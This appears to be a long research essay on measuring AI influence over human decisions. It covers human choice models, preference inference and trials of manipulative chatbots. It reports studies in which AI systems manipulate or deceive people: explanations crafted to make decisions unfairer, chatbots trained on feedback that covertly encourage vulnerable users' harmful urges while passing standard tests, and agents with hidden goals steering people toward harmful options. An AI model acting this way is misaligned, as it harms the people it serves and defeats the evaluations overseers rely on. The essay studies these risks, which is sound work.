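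Li and Yin trained a small neural network for each of four tasks to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They used these networks to find explanations that would push people towards a chosen answer, and compared the results with those of two standard kinds of explanation. In one experiment, they tried to make decisions less fair to one group, such as women in the income task. The manipulated explanations significantly increased one of two measures of unfairness in three of the four tasks. In another experiment, they tried to get people to follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks, and in the fourth it was already above 80 per cent.

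The human models behind these effects predicted only 65 to 79 per cent of decisions, when guessing would get half of them right. The least accurate model was the one for judging whether a text is biased, yet the manipulated explanations had significant effects in both experiments on that task. So a model that is mediocre at predicting individual decisions can still be useful for influencing them. The study mainly tests whether decisions moved in the intended direction, so it has no comparison like Dezfouli and colleagues' of 76.4 with 70 per cent.

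Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so the ratings show only that the manipulated explanations did not arouse suspicion when seen on their own. People who could compare the two kinds, or who were warned, might notice more.

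### When people adapt

The target's share under RaCaS rose during most of the session. By contrast, robots' influence on people often declines with repeated interaction. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that existing methods influence people in early interactions, but that people then learn to avoid or ignore the robot. They give the example of an autonomous car that merges by nudging into a driver's lane. The driver slows down and makes room the first few times, but after several encounters may speed up to keep the car out.

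Sagheb and colleagues attribute earlier methods' loss of influence to the assumption that a person always responds to the same action in the same way. In a mechanised game, this means the robot's model contains the person's current decision rule but no arrow from the robot's policy to that rule. Their method lets the robot learn how the person's strategy changes in response to the robot's behaviour. In tests with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people driving a simulated car, robots using this method kept their influence better than those using earlier methods over more than 25 interactions. The samples are small, and Sagheb and colleagues count only changes in human behaviour that help the robot, which is narrower than influence as defined here.

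A short test can miss this adaptation, as with the unpaid bonus. Suppose a model predicts that nudging raises the chance of yielding by 0.60 every time, but the true effect starts at 0.60 and shrinks by 10% with each encounter. A test with three encounters would find an average influence of 0.54 and seem to confirm the model. Over 25 encounters, the average would be 0.22.

One likely reason people adapted to the robots and not to RaCaS is that drivers can see what the car is doing and what they lose by yielding, while RaCaS participants never saw the rewards they missed. The security games also made adaptation difficult. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, participants learned only at the end whether their attacks had succeeded. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises existing models of attackers for ignoring how people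 change targets after a success or a failure. A defence that works well against a first attack may therefore work less well against later ones.

### Small stakes, short tasks and online samples

People in these experiments had little reason to guard against influence. Dezfouli and colleagues paid 40 cents plus a cent for each smiley face, and the RaCaS participants who strongly favoured one side found only about three fewer rewards than the others, which cost them about three cents. Yang and colleagues' participants earned 50 cents plus an average bonus of $1.45 for 40 games. None of these studies raised the pay, so they don't show whether the same people would be more careful with an AI that was steering their savings.

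The tasks were also short. Participants spent an average of 28 minutes on Yang and colleagues' 40 games, and the bandit task lasts 100 clicks. These experiments do not show whether a preference lasts beyond the session, or whether people would grow suspicious over weeks of use. Most participants were online workers, and the competition did not record age or gender, so its data cannot show whether either affects how easily people are influenced. Testing conversational AI on users raises further problems because the AI has far more options in a conversation than in a task with two squares.

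Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests caution about large effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a standardised effect of 1.16, but they cite a meta-analysis of nudges (small changes in how choices appear) that found an average of 0.04 after correcting for unpublished failures. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, add that the same kind of nudge can work very well in one setting and backfire in another, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. There is therefore little justification for applying a correction factor from one experiment to other settings, such as reducing every simulated influence by a quarter to match Dezfouli and colleagues' result.

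The experiments also restricted the AI. The bandit task required the adversary to reward both options equally, and the adversary could not speak to the participant, change the options or raise the payment. RaCaS and the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues both achieved an influence of 0.20 under these restrictions, few of which would apply to a commercial system. Most nudges in the field are also limited, because they do not react to each person's choices as an AI system can.

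## Choosing a human model from behaviour

Records of people's choices rule out some human models. But models that fit the same choices equally well can lead to very different estimates of AI influence, and in some cases more records of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

Suppose savers pick plan B 27 per cent of the time without a bonus. The plans differ in more than money, so the analyst doesn't know how much less B is worth to them. Taking logarithms of the two-option Boltzmann formula gives

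ln(P(B)/P(A)) = β·(U(B) − U(A))

The left side is −1. The data therefore fix the product of β and the utility difference, but neither of the two separately. Each row of this table fits the savers' choices exactly:

| β (per $100) | How much less B is worth | P(B) without bonus | P(B) with $150 bonus | Predicted influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $200 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 1 | $100 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
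| 2 | $50 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Trying the bonus once would settle the matter. If 62 per cent of savers then choose B, the log-odds have risen by 1.5 for an extra $150, so β is 1 per $100. This assumes that β is the same with and without the bonus and that every dollar adds the same utility. Even then, β is the product of how much savers care about money and how carefully they choose, and their choices can't separate the two. Forecasts for other bonuses need only the product, but the distinction matters for estimating how much savers lose, by their own standards, when they pick the worse plan.

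### Preferences and irrationality

The ambiguity is much greater if the analyst does not assume the Boltzmann formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which gives what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) equals the policy the person follows.

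For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy. More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst knows what the person does in every situation.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

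- The person wants nothing and just follows a fixed routine.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to compute the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for that behaviour. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines to that program. A realistic account probably adds many more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one anchoring experiment, for example, an irrelevant number changed what people would pay, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

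That last step is a conjecture, and what counts as short depends on the programming language. But one part of the result holds without it. If an analyst takes a realistic account and reverses both the planner and the reward function, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The analyst therefore cannot use simplicity even to tell whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

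Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. We constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on them. But they cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

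### What the ambiguity does to influence

An analyst who has observed choices under both the new policy and the baseline can calculate the influence without knowing what people want. All three absurd explanations give the same answer as the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore does not make a randomised trial of a bonus a worse measure of that bonus's influence.

Models of human rationality that fit the same behaviour can predict different amounts of influence for methods nobody has tried. Suppose the savings website preselects a plan, and a trial finds that 80 per cent of savers end up with B when B is preselected and 30 per cent when A is. Preselecting B instead of A has an influence of 0.50, whatever the reason. Savers may find switching a nuisance, which is a preference, or they may not notice that they can switch, which is a mistake. The trial fits both explanations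 equally well, but they predict different results if the website cuts switching from ten clicks to one. Preselection should lose most of its influence if savers dislike the clicks, and keep nearly all of it if they don't notice the option.

A second trial could settle this case, but an AI adviser may have thousands of possible messages and layouts, too many to test. An estimate of its power therefore nearly always relies on an assumption about why people choose as they do.

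Whether influence counts as manipulation also depends on how the analyst separates preferences from irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy, and concludes that they really like the products. The purchases fit either a rational person whose preferences have changed or a person who now acts against their unchanged preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI "overrides" a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores badly by their own reward function. Whether an AI has done this depends on which reward function the analyst assumes. They acknowledge that the definition is very broad, because it also covers an AI that merely fails to make someone more rational.

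An AI that is unsure about a person's preferences may still manipulate that person. Suppose an AI is 99 per cent sure that someone's original preferences are the true ones, and gives a 1 per cent chance to a new set it could instil. If the AI leaves the person alone, they get 10 units of value by either set of preferences. If it manipulates them, they get 9.5 by the original preferences and 100 by the new ones. The expected value of manipulating is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.4, which is more than 10, so an AI that maximises expected value would do it. The AI also chooses which preferences to instil, and can look for a set that is very easy to satisfy.

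### Wrong models in preference inference

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do, and researchers in the field have studied in detail how wrong human models affect the answer. Much, but not all, of this work applies to influence.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in a model of human behaviour are tolerable when data are unlimited. Their stricter standard requires the inferred preferences to rank all policies in the same order as the true preferences do. The weaker standard requires them to agree only on which policies are best.

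A model that assumes perfect optimality allows no mistakes under either standard. If some savers pick each plan, an analyst who treats every choice as optimal must conclude that the plans are equally good. The model then predicts that a $1 bonus for B would move everyone to B, an influence of 0.73. The true influence is 0.002 for savers with β = 1 per $100.

The Boltzmann model is more robust to wrong assumptions. It meets the weaker standard for anyone who picks each option at least occasionally and the best option most often. Under the stricter standard, the value of β can be wrong, because that only rescales the inferred utilities without changing their order, but every other assumption must be correct.

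A wrong β can distort an influence estimate even when the inferred order of preferences is right. In all three rows of the table above, savers value A more than B, and Skalse and Abate guarantee this kind of agreement. The predictions for the $150 bonus still range from 0.17 to 0.61. Inferring preferences to help a person may require only their order, but an influence estimate also requires the sizes of the utilities, because it combines them with a bonus of known size.

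Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which measures how much less a person values later rewards. This problem does carry over. Suppose plan A pays $1,000 in a year, plan B pays $900 today, and savers value a dollar in a year at 85 cents. A is then worth $850 to them, and at β = 1 they choose it 38 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes 95 cents values A at $950, and so explains the low take-up by concluding that something else about B is worth $100 to savers.

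If the website paid out plan A immediately, the share choosing A would rise to 73 per cent, an influence of 0.35. The analyst, still counting the imaginary $100, predicts 50 per cent and an influence of 0.12, even though both discount rates fit the original choices perfectly. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers only exact agreement about which policies are best, and they expect a nearly right discount rate to give nearly right preferences.

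### Systematic mistakes and random ones

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control, and then tried to infer their preferences. They used simulations because nobody knows real people's true preferences well enough to check the inferences.

When the analyst knew the bias, irrationality often made preferences easier to infer. In small random decision problems, every type of irrationality except loss aversion, at some strength, made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so watching them was hardly better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared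 enough about speed, which narrowed the four possibilities to about two.

Chan and colleagues found that assuming the wrong type of irrationality did far more harm than irrationality itself. When they treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the results could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. Assuming the right type but the wrong strength often gave better results than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness did less harm than treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy.

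One of the paper's examples shows how this would distort an influence estimate. A short-sighted agent goes to a small nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, which assumes that the agent sees both, this choice implies that the far reward isn't much better than the near one. The model would therefore predict that raising the far reward slightly will attract the agent, but the agent would not react until it learned to look further ahead. An adviser that pointed out the far reward could have a large influence on the agent, and the Boltzmann model would predict none.

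The Boltzmann formula also treats repeated mistakes as independent. If a saver has a 27 per cent chance of picking the worse plan each time, the chance of doing so 20 times in a row is about 4 in a trillion. A saver who misreads the same fee table every month would produce such a record, but an analyst would reasonably conclude from it that the saver prefers the "worse" plan. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated suboptimal actions distort any inference that assumes noisy rationality.

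### When small errors stay small

No human model will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the preferences inferred with it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the distortion can be large when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any finite set of observations, a person could behave arbitrarily close to the model and still have their preferences inferred badly wrong. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, however, and people's biases are unlikely to work that way.

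Their more hopeful result needs a smoothness condition. Roughly, if an option becomes more rewarding, the person must never become less inclined to take it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Formally, the logarithm of each choice probability must be strongly concave in the preference parameters θ, with some curvature c above zero. Then

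expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where KL divergence measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. But in their experiments, which included a lunar landing game played by real people, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the inferred preferences.

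The guarantee can be weak when people nearly always make the same choice, because such choices carry little information about how strong a preference is. If θ is β times the utility difference in a two-option Boltzmann choice, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing B. If p always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, then c is about 0.20 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If p can be as low as 0.01, the multiplier is about 200.

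Measuring influence does not require this condition, because the analyst can do it without inferring preferences. If the model's probability for B is wrong by at most δ under the new policy and δ₀ under the baseline, the influence is wrong by at most δ + δ₀. Each error is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence under that policy, so a divergence of 0.005 under both policies limits the error in influence to 0.10. But the model has to be accurate under both policies. Hong and colleagues' divergence is an average over the situations people ordinarily reach, and a new AI policy may lead them into different ones.

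### Which models predict people best

Several large comparisons have tested how well human models predict choices they were not fitted to. Wright and Leyton-Brown combined ten sets of experiments in which two people played a game once, giving 13,863 choices in 142 games. They fitted each model to some of the games and scored its predictions on the rest.

Nash equilibrium predicted people's choices poorly. In 82 per cent of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore had to mix in random choice to score it, and the best fit made more than half of the prediction random. Models with graded noise but no limit on reasoning beat models with limited reasoning steps but no graded noise on five data sets, and lost to them on five others, including the combined one. Quantal level-k, which has both graded noise and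 limited steps, predicted best overall, though not on every data set. A later hybrid with two adjustable parameters instead of five predicted slightly better.

A model can fit behaviour well even if its parameters do not mean what their names suggest. The quantal level-k fit classed 32 per cent of people as level 0, choosing at random. If these people really do choose at random, no AI policy can influence them in such games, and an AI's average influence on a choice between two options cannot exceed 0.68. But some of them may be behaving in ways that the model fails to describe, in which case an AI that understood them better could exceed that limit. Wright and Leyton-Brown regard both interpretations as possible and take the first seriously.

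Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, studied a larger set of choices, 93,460 in total, made by 4,673 people in 2,416 two-player games. Each player had two options, and people played each game once without feedback. As a benchmark, the researchers trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs, with no theory of how people think. They scored each model by its "completeness", the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the model achieved.

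| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, noisy choice and risk aversion, with the same settings in every game | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning and risk aversion, with noise and beliefs about others' noise varying by game | 96% |
| The same, with the mixture of reasoning levels also varying by game | 97% |

Letting the amount of noise vary by game closed most of the gap between 82 and 96 per cent. People chose less precisely in games that were harder to think through, such as those with awkward trade-offs between options. Zhu and colleagues built an index of this complexity and checked it on 500 new games. People took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the index, although both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

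This casts doubt on the assumption that β stays the same when an AI changes its policy, because an adviser can make a choice harder. If a confusing page halves a saver's β from 1 to 0.5, the chance of picking the worse plan rises from 27 to 38 per cent. The adviser gains an influence of 0.11 without paying anyone or saying anything false, while a model with a fixed β would predict zero influence.

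In both studies, the best-fitting settings imply that people expect others' choices to be noisier than those choices really are, or noisier than their own. Zhu and colleagues estimate an average precision of 9.28 for people's own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expect from the other player. Someone who expects the same of an AI adviser will resemble the saver who treats its payment as a coin flip.

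Other researchers have used machine learning to predict choices across many kinds of task. Centaur, for example, is a large language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. Unlike a model of payoff tables, this kind of model can make a prediction for any situation that someone can describe in words, including an AI's message, which is an advantage for studying advice and persuasion. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because a model can predict choices very well without separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

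### Fit, transfer and an AI that searches for weaknesses

Good prediction on familiar tasks is the easiest criterion to check and probably the least useful one for estimating power. Wright and Leyton-Brown were right to hold out whole games instead of individual choices, because otherwise a model can do well by memorising how people play a particular game. A stricter test for influence would hold out a whole method of influence, for example by fitting a model to data on bonuses and then testing it on preselection.

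Theory seems to help with this kind of transfer. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) combines a behavioural theory called BEAST with machine learning. The combined model predicted choices in unfamiliar experimental contexts better than direct generalisation from other data did. According to the paper, anchoring predictions on theory can help even where the theory alone predicts poorly.

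An interpretable model also lets an analyst ask what would happen if one part of a person's reasoning changed. Zhu and colleagues' 96 per cent model has separate terms for noise, risk aversion and beliefs about the other player, so an analyst can change the beliefs and leave the rest alone. The unrestricted network has no separate term for beliefs. In these games, being able to make such changes seems worth losing the last 4 per cent of predictive accuracy. How much accuracy would be lost outside these games is unknown. Zhu and colleagues caution that in real life the outcomes and other people's intentions are often ambiguous, and a table of payoffs leaves out that ambiguity.

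None of these criteria protects against an AI that searches for situations in which the model is wrong. Suppose an AI can choose which of many page layouts each saver sees, and savers pick the worse plan 27 per cent of the time on average. If their mistakes are random noise, the error rate is the same for every layout, so the choice of layout has no influence. If instead 27 per cent of the layouts mislead everyone and the rest mislead nobody, the average is the same, but an AI that used only the misleading layouts would raise the error rate to 100 per cent, an influence of 0.73. A model fitted to the average error rate would miss this influence.

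Hong and colleagues point out a similar problem for preferences. Some environments amplify small errors in the inferred preferences, so one cannot limit how badly a plan based on them will perform without knowing the environment in advance. An AI that optimises for influence is likely to seek out such environments. A contest that ranks human models by what the resulting policies achieve on real people, as the Choice Engineering Competition did, is therefore a more relevant test than one that ranks them by how well they predict behaviour.

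Live tests are expensive, so they are best run where the predictions of well-fitting models differ most. For the savings website, that means testing the one-click switch. Repeating the preselection trial with more savers would measure the 0.50 more precisely, but would not show whether savers dislike switching or just don't notice that they can.

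## Average and simulated users in tests for manipulation

Companies and governments that test chatbots for manipulation rarely write down a formula for how people choose, but their tests still assume a model of human behavior. A trial that reports only the average change in belief treats users as copies of one average participant. In an automated test, a language model plays the user, so its responses substitute for a person's. In other tests, a language model reads a conversation and judges how much it would influence someone.

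In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen defines influence much as Dahl did, but also counts changes in what people believe or feel. According to Gausen, the most common tests either check whether a model refuses to manipulate or have it talk to a simulated user. Both are cheap enough to run regularly, but neither measures an effect on people. To measure such effects, the institute prefers trials that randomly assign people to different AI systems.

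### What an average hides

Suppose a chatbot promotes a harmful product, and users rate the product from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Everyone starts at 0. Afterwards, 95 per cent of users are at 5 and the other 5 per cent are at 100. The average shift is

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75 points

If people buy the product once their rating passes 50, the chatbot's influence on buying is 0.05, or 50,000 buyers among a million users. A model with a single fitted person gives that person a rating of 9.75 and predicts no buyers.

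The average is even less informative if the chatbot can tell users apart. If it leaves the 95 per cent alone and still fully persuades the rest, the average shift falls to 5 points. A chatbot that moved everyone by 5 points without selling anything would have the same average shift.

AI systems can learn to single people out in this way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that were repeatedly trained to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. A few "gameable" users approved when the chatbot encouraged them to act on it, and the others did not. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified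 them from cues in their background information, even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a test with 100 randomly chosen users has about a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. With that share of gameable users, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so those tests did not reveal its harmful behaviour. Mixing safety data into the training improved some of these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

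Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate all the users in these experiments and designed the rules for their feedback. The results are good evidence that training can find a susceptible minority if one exists, but they do not show how many real people are susceptible.

### Trials on people

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 participants. Each person worked through three hypothetical dilemmas, about either money or emotional problems, and rated one good option and three harmful ones before and after talking to an AI. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent secretly tried to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third agent had the same kind of hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

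| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial dilemmas | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional dilemmas | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

Compared with the neutral agent, the manipulative agent had an influence of 0.33 in the financial dilemmas and 0.30 in the emotional ones. The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, which imply 0.27. The list of tactics made no significant difference to these rates.

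Each participant met only one agent, so the trial can't show exactly how many choices the manipulative agent changed. In the financial dilemmas, the manipulative agent must have caused a harmful switch in at least 61.4 − 28.3 = 33.1 per cent of cases. The figure could be as high as 61.4 per cent, if none of the people who switched with the manipulative agent would have switched with the neutral one.

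Susceptibility also seems to depend on the type of decision. In the financial dilemmas, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches. In the emotional ones, people with a stronger sense of obligation did better. Sabour and colleagues report other links, such as with unemployment and trust in AI, but these are weak enough to be due to chance. They also screened out people whose health conditions might make them vulnerable to distress. This was ethically right, but it probably excluded some of the people most at risk, so the trial may understate the danger to the public.

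*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two groups talked to an AI with a hidden goal, which was told not to deceive in one group and to use manipulative tactics in the other. The control group read cards that also favoured one side. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts. A belief "flipped" if it crossed the middle of a 100-point scale to the side being promoted, and people "committed money" by giving up or staking part of a bonus.

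| Outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flipped: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Belief flipped: public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Belief flipped: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI told to manipulate had an influence of 0.30 on whether beliefs about finance flipped, but only 0.09 for beliefs about health. Part of this gap arises because the health cards used as the baseline were unusually persuasive. In every domain, the effect on money was much smaller than on beliefs, so a test that measures only beliefs could badly overstate how much an AI changes what people do.

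Averaging over the three countries would also hide differences. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy tasks, participants in India were more likely to commit money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

The AI Security Institute's persuasion trial was larger still, with 77,000 people. Gausen reports that frontier models moved opinions by 12 to 16 percentage points, and that extra training could make small open models as persuasive as frontier ones. These figures are averages, so they do not show how far the most susceptible people moved.

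Influence can also change with exposure and knowledge. In a month-long trial of 3,500 people that Gausen describes, participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, which a single session could not have revealed. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people who role-played a language model's training had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded by an AI. If an AI persuaded half of the people who hadn't done the role-play, it would persuade about 37 per cent of those who had. An estimate from one population may therefore become outdated as people learn more about AI.

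### When a language model plays the user

Simulated users cost far less than trials with people and put nobody at risk. But earlier experiments with choice tasks found differences between models and people, and a simulator can be wrong in many more ways in a conversation.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies to a chatbot with simulated replies at the same point in the conversation. Real users objected after 20.5 per cent of messages that challenged their position and 8.2 per cent of messages that endorsed it. A simulator based on a GPT model objected after 27.1 per cent of messages of either kind. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right, and often disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold.

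A simulator that objects too often can still be useful for comparing two policies if the excess is the same under both, because it cancels out in the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 objected about twice as often as people did, but the gap in its objection rate between challenges and endorsements was 20 points, compared with 12 for people in the same conversations. The GPT-based simulator's rates were closer to the human ones on average, but it did not reproduce the gap at all. These comparisons are observational and language models labelled the replies, so Huang's figures for people are not clean estimates of the effect of a challenge.

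Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit replies that change their minds. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones and asked eight language models, each playing the original poster, whether each reply had worked. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Some of these errors may come from noise in the human data, because a poster might never have read an unsuccessful reply.

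The models' estimates of how easily people change their minds differed sharply. GLM-4.7 accepted about 33 per cent of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80 per cent, although exactly half had persuaded the real poster. All eight models accepted fewer replies when they judged as outside observers instead of playing the poster. An evaluator could therefore lower an AI's measured influence just by rewording the simulator's instructions. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals, so a test that relied on these models would probably underestimate how much an AI influences people through their feelings.

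A third comparison tests language models as judges that predict belief change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. The researchers recorded each person's belief on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. They then gave four language models the conversation and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second. Predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.38 to 0.46.

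That is better than nothing, but predictions for individuals were poor. Actual shifts had a median near 0 and a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average shift for everyone would give a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 22. The best model's error was 20, and Llama-3.1-70B's was 21.9. Details of people's personality and background did not consistently improve the predictions. These judges therefore predict who is susceptible only slightly better than a single average does.

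The direction of the error varies with the model and the task:

| Stand-in for people | Difference from people | Likely effect on measured influence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-based user whose mistaken belief the chatbot endorses | Objects 58% of the time; people object 12% | Too low |
| GLM-4.7 playing a Reddit poster | Accepts 33% of replies; people accepted 50% | Too low |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite playing a Reddit poster | Accepts 80% of replies; people accepted 50% | Too high |
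| GPT-4o predicting a belief shift | 1.3 points too small on average | Slightly too low |
| Llama-3.1-70B predicting a belief shift | 2.8 points too large on average | Slightly too high |

The top row matters most for chatbots that flatter users. People rarely object when a chatbot agrees with their mistakes, so a simulator that corrects those mistakes makes flattery look far less effective than it is.

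In other settings, simulated users are too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on tasks that an AI agent carries out for a user, and found that this excessive cooperation raised the agents' success rates above those with real people.

The simulator can also change how the AI behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues told the AI to manipulate, they found manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies to people and 64.5 per cent of its replies to simulated users. Without that instruction, the figures were 8.8 and 22.3 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had set the simulated users' resistance in advance and could prompt the AI more aggressively when no real person was involved. Still, a forecast based on the simulated figures would have been more than twice the rate people encountered.

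Some errors may be fixable. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that language models misjudged people's starting opinions, and that simulated changes of mind matched human ones only when the models began with realistic opinions. An evaluator can collect people's starting opinions with a short survey. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) came closer to the range of real behaviour by combining simulators that behave differently. This may help less with persuasion, because Chen and colleagues found that language models agreed with one another much more than with people, and averaging does not remove an error they share.

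A simulated user can sound human and still change its beliefs in ways a person wouldn't, so sounding human is a weaker test than responding like a human. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gave a simulated user an explicit network of linked beliefs. Its conversations scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, about the same as real ones, while an ordinary simulated user scored 65. However, these scores came from another language model rather than from human judges.

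### A large effect is not proof of manipulation

A patient who learns that a drug has failed a safety trial may go from being certain to take it to being certain to refuse it. The influence is 1, and the patient has reasoned well. Perfectly rational people are often the easiest to influence with good evidence, because they act on it every time.

Akbulut and colleagues separate the process, meaning the tactics an AI uses, from the outcome, meaning whether beliefs change. Rational persuasion gives someone relevant facts and sound reasons that they can examine. Manipulation gets around their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and it wrongs the person even if it fails. Process and outcome need separate measurements because neither predicts the other well. In the policy conversations, the share of replies with manipulative tactics more than tripled when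 the AI was told to manipulate, but the share of flipped beliefs rose only from 46 to 49 per cent, not a significant difference. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief.

Shen and colleagues also found little connection between manipulation scores and changes in belief. They applied nine scores from earlier work on detecting manipulation to their conversations, and only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, at only 0.14.

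None of this makes the less manipulative AI's influence legitimate, because it still hid its goal, and Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that a hidden goal can do as much harm as a list of tactics. True statements don't necessarily make influence legitimate either, since the prosecutor who reported every finding honestly still got innocent people convicted by choosing what to investigate.

A useful check is to have the same AI argue for the better option in some conversations and the worse option in others. People who weigh the evidence should shift their views more when the AI argues for the better option. If people shift equally in both cases, as the judge who believed every message did, the AI's influence does not depend on the quality of its argument. This test needs questions with a known best answer, which are easier to write about fees than about politics.

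### Thresholds for harmful manipulation

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The baseline is a world without generative AI, but the framework sets no numerical cutoff and does not specify which users' beliefs and behavior must change.

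Those omissions allow opposite verdicts on the chatbot that fully persuades 5 per cent of users. Its average shift of under 10 points may not seem substantial, but 50,000 buyers among a million users may well seem so.

European law puts more weight on results. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act at least recognises that some users are more vulnerable than others. But to judge before release whether harm is likely, a company still has to predict how users will respond, which requires a human model. Experiments can only partly answer the question, because researchers aren't allowed to inflict significant harm on participants. Gausen explains in a talk how the AI Security Institute measures influence, but doesn't propose a level at which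 it becomes unacceptable.

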